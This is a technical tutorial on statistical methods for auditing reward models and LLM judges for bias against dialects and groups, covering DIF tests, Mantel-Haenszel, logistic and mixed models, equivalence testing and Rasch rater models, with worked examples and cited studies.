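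Matching responses on correctness works if quality means only correctness. Usually, a reward model should also score how clearly an answer is explained. If correct responses in one language tend to have thinner explanations than those in another, they deserve lower scores, but the difference would look like bias if the responses were matched only on correctness.

Human ratings cover more of what makes a response good, but raters have to understand the dialect or language and judge it without prejudice. A response's dialect is difficult to hide from the person rating it. Ziems, Chen and colleagues first asked AAL speakers whether sentences were acceptable. The answers varied mostly because people disagreed about what was socially acceptable to say, so the researchers asked about grammar and social acceptability separately. An auditor who wants ratings of correctness or helpfulness may need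 to separate the questions in the same way.

Auditors without human ratings can match responses on other automatic scores, such as the average from several other reward models or the other criteria in a rubric. Exam designers similarly match pupils on their total test score. As Briggs notes in the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, such matching can't reveal a bias that all the items share.

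A majority of biased scorers can be just as misleading. Suppose four of five reward models take a point off every response in a dialect and the fifth is fair. A dialect response that averages 2 from the four biased models is then as good as an SAE response that averages 3 from them. If the auditor instead matches it with an SAE response that also averages 2, the fair model scores the dialect response a point higher and so seems to favour the dialect. Exam designers often drop items that show DIF from the matching score and rerun the analysis, but here that could remove the only fair scorer.

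### How noisy ratings make a fair reward model look biased

Matching on human ratings can produce false evidence of bias even if the raters are completely fair. Suppose that true quality averages 6 among SAE responses and 5 among responses in another dialect, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The ratings have a reliability of 0.7 within each group, which means that 70% of their variance comes from true quality and 30% from error. If quality and error are normally distributed, then

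expected true quality = group mean + 0.7 × (rating − group mean)

Now take two responses that both have a rating of 5.5.

SAE: 6 + 0.7 × (5.5 − 6) = 5.65

Other dialect: 5 + 0.7 × (5.5 − 5) = 5.35

When both responses are rated 5.5, the SAE response is still 0.3 standard deviations better on average. A rating of 5.5 is below average for SAE, so an SAE response with that rating is more likely to have been rated too low than too high. The same rating is above average for the other dialect, so a response in that dialect is more likely to have been rated too high. The gap is 0.3 at every rating because it equals (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group means.

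A reward model that measured true quality perfectly would therefore score the SAE responses 0.3 higher at each rating, which would look exactly like uniform DIF against the dialect. Collecting more responses would only make this false result more statistically significant. The error can also hide real bias. If the reward model added 0.3 to every response in the dialect, the two effects would cancel and the model would appear fair.

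Collecting more ratings of each response helps. If raters' errors are independent, averaging k ratings raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1)).

| Ratings per response | Reliability | False gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Another remedy is to adjust each rating with the formula for expected true quality and match responses on the adjusted ratings. The formula has to move each rating towards the mean of its own group, because moving them all towards the overall mean would leave the false gap in place. Well-made matched pairs avoid the problem, since both groups contain the same responses and so have the same average quality.

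### Conditioning on true scores

Researchers who study automated essay scoring have the same problem, because they compare a machine's scores with imperfect human ratings. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) applied methods from test fairness to this problem in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) set out two tests in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*. Both tests condition on an essay's true score, which is the average rating it would get from all possible raters. They can't detect bias that all raters share, because that bias is part of the true score.

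They criticise the most common check, which compares each group's average machine score with its average human rating. Suppose that essays with the same true score get the same machine score on average in every group, and that the machine's scores are the best straight-line prediction of the true scores and account for 80% of their variance. A group whose true average is 0.5 above the overall mean will then have an average machine score only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 above it. The check would wrongly suggest that the machine underrates the group by 0.1.

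The first of their own tests is errors-in-variables regression. An ordinary regression would predict the machine's score from the human rating and the group, and rating errors would make its slope too shallow. Johnson and McCaffrey correct the slope by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the ratings. In the example with a reliability of 0.7, the ratings have a variance of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 within each group, of which 0.43 is error. The perfect reward model's scores and the ratings have a covariance of 1, so

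ordinary slope = 1 / 1.43 = 0.7, and the group difference = 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3

corrected slope = 1 / (1.43 − 0.43) = 1, and the group difference = 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

The correction depends on a good estimate of reliability. If the auditor estimated it at 0.8, the corrected slope would be 0.875 and a false difference of 0.125 would remain. Estimating reliability requires a second rating for some responses. In Johnson and McCaffrey's data, about 5% of the answers had one.

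Their second test fits a structural equation model, which treats the true score as a hidden variable behind both the human ratings and the machine's score. The test checks whether the machine's intercept, slope and error variance are the same in every group, so it can also detect non-uniform DIF and unequal spread.

Johnson and McCaffrey applied both tests to a simple automated scorer on three questions from a middle school reading assessment, with over 16,000 answers to each. The structural equation test found significant unfairness on all three questions, but the regression found it on only two. On the other question, the regression's statistic was 9.88, below the 12.59 needed for significance at the 5% level. The tests may have disagreed there because the machine's slope or error variance differed between groups without a clear overall shift. With so many answers, even a very small difference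 can be significant, so Johnson and McCaffrey recommend measuring its size too.

Audits of less common dialects are likely to have the opposite problem, too few rated responses. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to be more robust in small samples.

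## Statistical tests when quality is observed

Once an auditor has a quality measure for each response, the right test depends on whether the responses come in matched pairs and whether the outcome is a score or a pass/fail result. The tests below assume the quality measure is correct, so errors in it carry over into their results.

### Paired differences

With matched pairs, such as SAE responses and their AAL rewrites, the auditor tests the differences in score.

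1. For each pair, compute d = r(x, AAL version) − r(x, SAE version).
2. Find the mean of the n differences, d̄, and their standard deviation, s.
3. Compute the standard error, s / √n.
4. Divide d̄ by the standard error. In a large sample, a result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, which means that a fair reward model would produce one this extreme less than 5% of the time.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the same standard to LLM judges. If a change preserves an answer's content and logic, the answer's expected score should stay the same.

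Pairing makes the test much more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points in each dialect and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95. The differences then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 4 × (1 − 0.95)) = 0.63, so 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.032. Comparing 400 SAE responses with 400 unrelated AAL responses would give a standard error of 0.141, so matching the paired test's precision would take 20 times as many responses.

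A mean difference near zero can hide a bias that changes with quality. To check, the auditor can fit a line to the differences:

d = α + β · (quality − average quality)

Here α is the bias at average quality, and a β other than zero indicates non-uniform DIF. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the auditor can average them before testing or use a clustered bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random samples of whole prompts.

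If the outcome is pass or fail, McNemar's test takes the place of the paired difference test. It uses only the pairs whose two versions get different outcomes. With b pairs in which only the SAE version passes and c in which only the AAL version does,

chi-square = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If 1,000 pairs include 60 of the first kind and 30 of the second, the statistic is 900 / 90 = 10. This exceeds the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the three-point gap in acceptance rates is significant. A permutation test can also check significance by repeatedly swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

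Both tests require a record of which outcomes belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, kept right-or-wrong results for each experimental condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run either test. It calls its finding that two conditions were equivalent only suggestive.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Often the two groups' responses are different texts that the auditor has sorted into levels of quality. The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups' pass rates within each level and combines the results. For a reward model, a pass can mean a score above a filter's threshold. The test comes from medical statistics, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions.

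1. At each quality level, count the SAE passes (A), SAE fails (B), AAL passes (C) and AAL fails (D). Their total is N.
2. Compute the common odds ratio, Σ(A·D / N) / Σ(B·C / N), where Σ means the sum over the levels.
3. At each level, find the number of SAE passes to expect if dialect made no difference, E = (A + B)(A + C) / N, and its variance, V = (A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (N²(N − 1)).
4. Compute chi-square = (|ΣA − ΣE| − 0.5)² / ΣV and compare it with 3.84.

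In an invented example, each dialect has 100 responses at each of three quality levels.

| Quality | SAE pass / fail | AAL pass / fail | Odds ratio | E | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 80 | 12 / 88 | 1.83 | 16 | 6.75 |
| Medium | 50 / 50 | 36 / 64 | 1.78 | 43 | 12.32 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 69 / 31 | 1.80 | 74.5 | 9.55 |

common odds ratio = (8.8 + 16 + 12.4) / (4.8 + 9 + 6.9) = 37.2 / 20.7 = 1.80

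chi-square = (|150 − 133.5| − 0.5)² / 28.62 = 8.95, p = 0.003

At equal quality, the odds of passing are 1.8 times as high for SAE responses. The gap in pass rates varies from 8 to 14 percentage points across quality levels, but the odds ratio is nearly the same at every level, which fits uniform DIF.

With this layout, an odds ratio above 1 favours SAE. The documentation for *difmh*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives the same formula but describes values above 1 as favouring the group that would be AAL in this example. Working out one table by hand and comparing the result with a program's output shows which group values above 1 favour.

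The quality levels should be narrow, because wide ones can make a fair filter look biased. Suppose a fair filter passes 20% of weak responses and 80% of strong ones in both dialects. If 600 of 1,000 SAE responses are strong but only 400 of 1,000 AAL responses are, merging the two levels gives pass rates of 56% and 44%, and an odds ratio of 1.62 instead of 1. *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (Socha, DeMars and colleagues, 2015) also recommends narrow levels whenever there are enough data to fill them.

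### The A, B and C categories

Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American exam organisation, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio)

In the example, delta is −2.35 × ln(1.80) = −1.38, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.26 to −0.50. A negative delta means the item is harder for the group the auditor is concerned about. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the rules ETS uses to classify exam questions.

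| Category | Rule | Use in exams |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delta is not significantly different from 0, or its size is below 1 | Preferred |
| B | Everything else | Allowed if category A has too few suitable questions |
| C | Size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 | Only if essential, with a written reason and an independent review |

The example belongs in category B because delta is significantly different from 0 and its size is between 1 and 1.5. Category C also requires the size to be significantly greater than 1. With this many responses, delta would have to reach about −1.9 to meet that requirement, according to a rule of thumb in *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, part of the documentation for the test-analysis program Winsteps.

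Many researchers call category B "moderate", which may understate the harm for a reward model. A moderate bias in one exam question changes a pupil's total only slightly, because the exam has many questions. But when a reward model filters training data, a single threshold determines whether each response is kept. In the example, the filter accepts 150 SAE responses and 117 equally good AAL responses, or 22% fewer.

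Category A has the opposite weakness because it includes items with too little data to show a significant difference. An auditor could therefore get an A by testing very few responses.

### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose the SAE passes in the example stay at 20, 50 and 80, but the AAL passes are 35, 50 and 65. Weak AAL responses now pass more often than weak SAE responses, and strong ones pass less often. The two effects cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

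One remedy is to add a test for a trend in the odds ratios across quality levels. In *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, Penfield (2003) found in simulations that combining this test with Mantel-Haenszel detected DIF well with few false alarms.

Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF in one equation. With P for the probability of passing and group set to 1 for AAL and 0 for SAE,

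ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1 · quality + β2 · group + β3 · quality · group

The auditor fits three versions of the equation:

1. quality only;
2. quality and group;
3. quality, group and their product.

If version 2 fits significantly better than version 1, there is evidence of uniform DIF. If version 3 fits significantly better than version 2, there is evidence of non-uniform DIF. The test statistic for each step is twice the increase in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, and the 5% cut-off is again 3.84.

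Briggs applies these steps to a question from a mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. Adding the group term gives a statistic of 18.49, and adding the product gives 0.002, so the question shows only uniform DIF.

With the quality levels coded as −1, 0 and 1, the original dialect example gives a group coefficient of about −0.59 and a product coefficient of about 0.01. Multiplying the group coefficient by 2.35 gives −1.38, the same delta as before. In the version with AAL passes of 35, 50 and 65, the group coefficient is 0 and the product coefficient is −0.77, which is significant (p = 0.001).

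The outcome can be a win instead of a pass, meaning the response outscores a fixed rival response to the same prompt. Comparing the two scores cancels any constant the reward model adds to all scores for that prompt. Logistic regression can use quality ratings without sorting them into levels, and it can include other features, such as length.

Detecting non-uniform DIF takes more data than detecting uniform DIF. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) simulated tests with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. Logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF.

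### A mixed model for continuous scores

Turning scores into passes discards information. A mixed linear model keeps the scores and allows for differences between prompts. For response j to prompt i,

r_ij = β0 + β1 · quality_ij + β2 · group_ij + β3 · quality_ij · group_ij + u_i + v_i · group_ij + ε_ij

The coefficients β2 and β3 measure uniform and non-uniform DIF as before, but now in reward points. The term u_i raises or lowers all the scores for one prompt, and v_i lets the gap between groups differ from prompt to prompt. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how much they vary.

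Leaving out v_i can make a gap look statistically significant when it isn't. Suppose an auditor scores 20 SAE and 20 AAL responses of equal quality for each of 50 prompts. The error term has a standard deviation of 1, and the dialect gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct standard error for the average gap is √(0.5² / 50 + 0.1 / 50) = 0.084, but a model without v_i would give about 0.046. An average gap of 0.12 would then appear to be 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.4.

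Researchers have used such models to test other language technology. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tests for gender bias in models that fill in missing words. Gender is a fixed effect, like β2, while sentence templates and trait words are random effects, so that the result generalises beyond the particular sentences tested. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) instead treats language as a random effect, alongside prompt, brand and AI provider. This estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from language, but it gives no coefficient for the gap between two particular languages. The model also has no term for language effects that vary by prompt, so any such effects are included in the error term.

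A mixed model cannot separate the effect of group from the effect of prompt if each prompt appears in only one group, as when Hindi responses answer only Hindi prompts. Any difference between the groups' prompt constants then becomes part of β2. The model tests for differences in average scores, so someone auditing a filter still needs to compare pass rates.

### Anchors and purification

When auditors match responses on their total score across several rubric criteria or reward models, the match is fair only if those criteria or models are anchors, meaning items free of group bias.

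Exam designers look for anchors by purification. As Zieky describes the process at ETS, analysts first test every question for DIF, matching people on their total score. They then remove the questions with high DIF from the total, match people on the new total, and test again. Some programs repeat the cycle until the same questions are flagged twice in a row.

The procedure is circular, because finding the biased items requires a fair total, which can't be built until those items are known. Halpin (2025) notes in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that purification produces too many false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. Later tests also assume the anchors are fair, so they understate the uncertainty.

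The choice of total score can greatly change how many items show DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested 398 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They found DIF in 13 requests when they matched the models on overall refusal score, but in only one when they matched them separately on direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. The overall score may have mixed different abilities. But matching on the narrower scores may have hidden real differences between the developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, so it's unclear which result is right.

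In an audit of rubric grades, matching responses on their total score across all criteria could similarly make a fair grammar criterion look biased if responses in two dialects are equally helpful overall but differ in grammar. An auditor should therefore report results for each plausible matching score.

### Robust and regularized methods

Halpin's alternative does not require anchors chosen in advance. It estimates each item's difficulty separately in the two groups, then looks for items whose between-group difference is unlike the rest. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. Seven are 0.3 units harder for AAL responses to pass than for SAE responses, and three are 0.9 units harder. The average difference is 0.48. Treating that as the real gap in quality would make the seven look biased in favour of AAL by 0.18 and understate the bias of the three against it. Using the median difference of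 0.3 instead gives the seven no bias and the three a bias of 0.6 against AAL.

Halpin uses a weighted average that gives less weight to items further from the centre and none to extreme ones. This average is robust to differential item functioning (DIF) in fewer than half of the items, but if most items were biased, the fair ones would look biased.

DIF can be that common when the groups are languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how language models answer the same questions in English and in translation. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions showed DIF relative to English, rising to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. The paper tests models' answers rather than reward scores, but the criteria in a translated rubric could also show DIF.

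Regularized methods estimate every possible DIF effect at once and charge a price for each. The most common version, the lasso, maximises

fit − τ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all DIF effects)

*The regDIF R Package* (2023) describes software that estimates DIF effects for several group variables together, such as dialect, topic and length. A high τ forces every DIF effect to zero. The software lowers τ in steps, letting in the effects that improve the fit most, and chooses the version with the best balance between fit and number of effects. It can also use an observed quality measure instead of estimating quality from the items.

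The results still need checking. In the package's demonstration on simulated data, the lasso reported six DIF effects, two of them false, and missed two real ones. Student and McCormick warn that the lasso tends to keep one large effect and shrink the others. If AAL responses in the sample are mostly about music, the lasso might therefore attribute a dialect bias to the topic.

### Correcting for many tests

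An audit of five reward models in four dialects involves 20 tests. If all the models are fair and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The dialect example has a p-value of 0.0028, so it would miss significance as one of 20 tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank × 0.05 / 20, and flags that result and all those before it.

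The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are when several reward models score the same responses. Stewart and colleagues avoided this by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no DIF. They recorded the largest test statistic in each set and flagged an item in the real data only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums.

All these corrections reduce false alarms but also make real bias harder to detect. If an auditor adds many unimportant comparisons, a real bias could stop being statistically significant after correction, so it is better to choose a few main comparisons before seeing the scores.

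### How large a difference matters

With enough pairs, almost any difference is statistically significant. In the paired example, where the differences had a standard deviation of 0.63, an average gap of 0.02 points across 10,000 pairs would be 3.2 standard errors from zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the favoured version a 50.5% chance of beating an equally good version, instead of 50%.

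In a survey of 180,553 adolescents, Cichrová and colleagues found significant DIF between 11-year-olds and 15-year-olds in six of eight health complaints, but they concluded that only two, sleep difficulties and stomach ache, had enough DIF to matter. In their simulations with samples of 200 or fewer, by contrast, about 5% of the items without DIF were significant, and most of those appeared to have large DIF, because only a large estimate can be significant in a small sample.

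How large an effect looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. A delta of −1 lowers the acceptance rate from 50% to 39.5%, but from 95% only to 92.5%. Another common measure is the increase in R², the share of variation explained, when a group term is added to a logistic regression. Under one widely used rule, an increase below 0.035 is negligible, and the upper cut-off is 0.07. Cichrová and colleagues found that this rule correctly classified only 27% of simulated items with uniform DIF, while their own cut-offs, 0.01 for moderate and 0.021 for large, correctly classified 63%. An auditor using the older rule could therefore dismiss a bias that counts as large on the delta scale.

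The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the standard formula, in which the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times the standard error. With the 600 responses in the Mantel-Haenszel example, delta has a standard error of 0.45, so the test can reliably detect only a delta of about 1.25 or more. Detecting a delta of 1 would take about 950 responses. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* cites a simulation study in which 200 people were enough to detect only severe DIF.

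### Equivalence tests

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that a reward model is fair, since the test may have been too small. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a margin Δ, the smallest bias that would matter, and tries to reject two hypotheses about the true average difference μ:

H1: μ ≤ −Δ

H2: μ ≥ +Δ

Rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level shows that the bias lies within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ gives the same result. The table applies the test to the paired example with a margin of 0.1 points.

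| Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | −0.030 to −0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | −0.160 to −0.140 | Yes | No, the bias is larger |

Only the second audit supports a pass, even though its difference is significant and the first audit's is not. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar case, in which listeners rated sound settings chosen by two AI models. The ratings differed by 0.115 on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero but lies inside the chosen margin of 0.25. If a reward model in the paired example had no bias, about 340 pairs would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.1.

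The hardest part is justifying the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gaps it treats as important are 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. For a reward model, the margin should depend on how the model is used. For a filter, it could be a two-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates at equal quality. For a best-of-N system, it could be a 0.1-point penalty, which would give a response a 47.5% chance of beating an equally good one.

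The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has over 11,000 paired trials, instead reports the narrowest margin that its data support. This figure is useful, but it only rules out larger effects, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out. Whether the remaining effect is small enough is a separate judgement. One of the latter paper's own bounds was so wide that it counts the result as inconclusive.

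Equivalence tests also exist for the Mantel-Haenszel statistic. *Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis* (Casabianca and Lewis, 2018) describes a version in which an item stays in the exam only if the test rejects the hypothesis that it has DIF. In the dialect example, the 90% interval for delta runs from −2.11 to −0.64, so the reward model fails a test with a margin of 1.

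The auditor should test equivalence at each quality level and for each group, and pass the reward model only if it passes every test. A single test of the overall odds ratio can miss biases that cancel out across quality levels. For example, the reward model that passed 35, 50 and 65 AAL responses had a common odds ratio of exactly 1, so with enough data it would pass that test. Requiring the model to pass every test removes the need to correct for the number of tests, because a model whose bias exceeds the margin in any one comparison has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

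## Rater models that estimate quality and bias together

The tests in the previous section require a quality measure for every response in advance. Rater models instead estimate response quality and rater strictness together, from one table of ratings. They come from exam marking, where some examiners are harsher than others. Researchers have mostly applied them to prompted LLM judges, so almost all the evidence below concerns judges rather than trained reward models.

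### The many-facet Rasch model

The simplest version, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, describes pass-or-fail verdicts. With θ_n for the quality of response n and δ_i for the difficulty of item i, such as one criterion in a rubric,

ln(odds of passing) = θ_n − δ_i

A response whose quality equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The many-facet version adds a severity α_j for each rater j:

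ln(odds of passing) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j

Raters often choose between several ordered grades. The model then describes each step up the scale, with a threshold τ_k for the step from grade k−1 to grade k:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, a criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the thresholds are −1 for the step from poor to fair and 1 for the step from fair to good.

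| Rater's severity | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The model can separate quality from severity because it assumes that a response has the same quality whoever rates it, and that a rater is equally severe on every response. It has no slopes, so it also assumes that every rater is equally sensitive to quality. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition keep this equation fixed and treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the raters, the items or the definition of quality.

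### Adding a term for each rater and group

A rater who is stricter with some groups of texts than with others breaks the assumption of a single severity. This is differential rater functioning, and one more term measures it:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

Here β_jm is the extra severity of rater j towards texts in group m. If a rater has a general severity of 0 and a β of 1 for AAL, an AAL response in the example above gets the grades in the table's bottom row, while an equally good SAE response gets those in the top row. Because e^β is an odds ratio, a β of 0.4 divides the odds of each step up the scale by 1.49.

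Ratings alone can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. If every rater is 0.5 stricter with AAL, subtracting 0.5 from every β for AAL and from the quality of every AAL response leaves all the predictions unchanged.

A bad choice of anchor can also make fair items look biased and biased items look fair. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five test items, of which three are fair and two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst uses the most biased item as the anchor, that item looks fair, the three fair items look biased against the group by 0.8, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher. These estimates predict exactly the same answers as the true values. The difference between any two items' biases is also unchanged, so the data can show that two items treat the group differently, but not which of them is biased.

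Matched pairs solve this problem for dialects. The auditor gives both versions of a response the same quality, θ, so a bias the models share can't be mistaken for a difference in quality. In an invented example, three reward models on a common scale score the AAL versions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 points lower. Without the pairing, the auditor might instead assume that the three biases average zero.

| Reward model | Penalty with equal quality in each pair | Penalty if the average must be zero |
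|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On the assumption that the biases average zero, the fairest of the three appears to favour AAL and to be the most biased.

### Getting enough ratings

The model needs ratings that overlap. If one rater scores only SAE responses and another scores only AAL responses, the model can't separate the effect of a strict rater from that of weak responses. Human examiners read only a share of the scripts, so exam boards have to plan the overlap, but every automated rater can score every text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs each score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times. With no scores missing, the model ranked the LLMs by severity in the same order as their simple average scores did. The whole study, which also covered 1,400 English essays, cost about $460.

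A panel of reward models could supply the same kind of grid. Their scores are continuous, so a straight-line version of the model suits them better than grades:

r_nj = λ_j · θ_n − α_j − β_jm + ε_nj

The slope λ_j allows for reward models that use different units. Estimating the slopes and error variances requires at least three reward models unless the auditor has other information about quality. The severity α_j has little meaning for a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. However, β_jm still measures a difference between groups. Each prompt needs responses from every group, as with the mixed model in the previous section.

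Rubric criteria can also serve as items. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) gave each criterion a difficulty and a slope, which a neural network predicts from the prompt and the criterion's text. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the system estimates the level of quality that best explains those marks and uses it as the reward in GRPO. A small model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the usual weighted total. Their equations have no term for groups, but an auditor could let each criterion's difficulty differ by dialect. With one judge marking all the criteria, this would show which criteria are relatively harder for AAL responses, but not whether the judge marks AAL responses down on all of them.

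The model also assumes that the remaining errors are independent, but errors in scores from a single LLM call often aren't. A judge's general impression of a text can affect every sub-score, which examiners call a halo effect. Sunkavalli's scores for the same essay were much more alike than the model allows. Scoring each of the five criteria in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation between criterion scores from 0.31 to 0.16 in the six cheapest LLMs. Reward models trained on the same preference data may also share errors, in which case five of them provide less evidence than five independent raters would.

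Varying the rater is essential because a study with one judge and one prompt can't distinguish the judge's errors from features of the texts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-part checklists. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, yet a standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). The coefficient didn't reveal these errors, but comparing the verdicts with the correct ones showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that an answer had left out and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained.

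An auditor with a single reward model might look for a test that works with a single score. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes such a test for surveys that measure something with only one question, but recommends against using it whenever several questions are available. The test uses only the answers and the group labels, so it can't separate uniform DIF from impact.

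### Nine LLMs rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol's study is the most detailed test of differential rater functioning in LLMs so far. It draws its texts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. Ten survey questions, ranging from mild to severe, ask about sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and whether the comment is hate speech overall. The study tested nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

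In this study, θ_n is a comment's hatefulness, and a rater with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. The researchers first fitted the model to the human ratings. They then fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from those ratings, so that fitting the LLMs' ratings changed only the severities and thresholds.

All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so at each step up the scale, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

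The overall figure doesn't show the differences between questions. Of 90 terms, each for one LLM on one question, 30 were significant. The LLMs were especially quick to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally slow to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 65% of people called a comment dehumanising when it used profanity while telling an immigrant to learn the language, compared with 22% of the LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol think the LLMs read the severe questions more literally and label almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group as hate speech, perhaps because of safety training.

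To test for differences between targeted groups, the researchers used 5,990 comments. At least four people had rated each one, and at least 75% of them agreed on which group it targeted. The comments targeted 14 groups, giving 126 combinations of LLM and group.

| Target of the comment | How the LLMs differed from the human scale |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged more readily |
| Jewish people | Most flagged more readily |
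| Gay people | Generally flagged less readily |
| Black people | More capable LLMs generally flagged less readily, less capable ones more readily |

Sachdeva and Boudol report that 82 of the 126 terms were significant, with the most in Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1. They don't give the cut-off for this count, and their chart marks any result with p < 0.1. Even at that cut-off, chance alone would produce only about 13 significant terms. But the tests treat the ten answers about a comment as independent evidence. If those answers reflect one general impression, as Sunkavalli's essay scores did, the real uncertainty is larger and fewer of the 82 terms would remain significant.

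The researchers also reversed the order of the questions for a smaller set of 70 comments, putting genocide first and sentiment last. Most of the LLMs became more severe. The change was significant for the four least capable, whose odds of each step towards a more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. An auditor should therefore use the same prompt layout for every group, because a change of layout could look like a change in severity.

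Fitting the model can also show that a rating scale doesn't work. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving from "neither" to "agree". When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the LLMs' answers alone, the thresholds between grades were out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Measuring agreement between raters, the usual check, would not have revealed this, since the LLMs agreed well with one another about violence. A common remedy is to merge neighbouring grades.

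### What a human anchor can show

The comments' hatefulness scores come from people, so each rater-by-group term measures how an LLM differs from those people but doesn't show whether the LLM or the people are biased. Suppose the human raters underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.4. An LLM that rated every comment correctly would get a β of −0.4, or an odds ratio of 0.67, and would look too quick to flag these comments, while an LLM that had learned the human bias would get a β of 0 and look unbiased.

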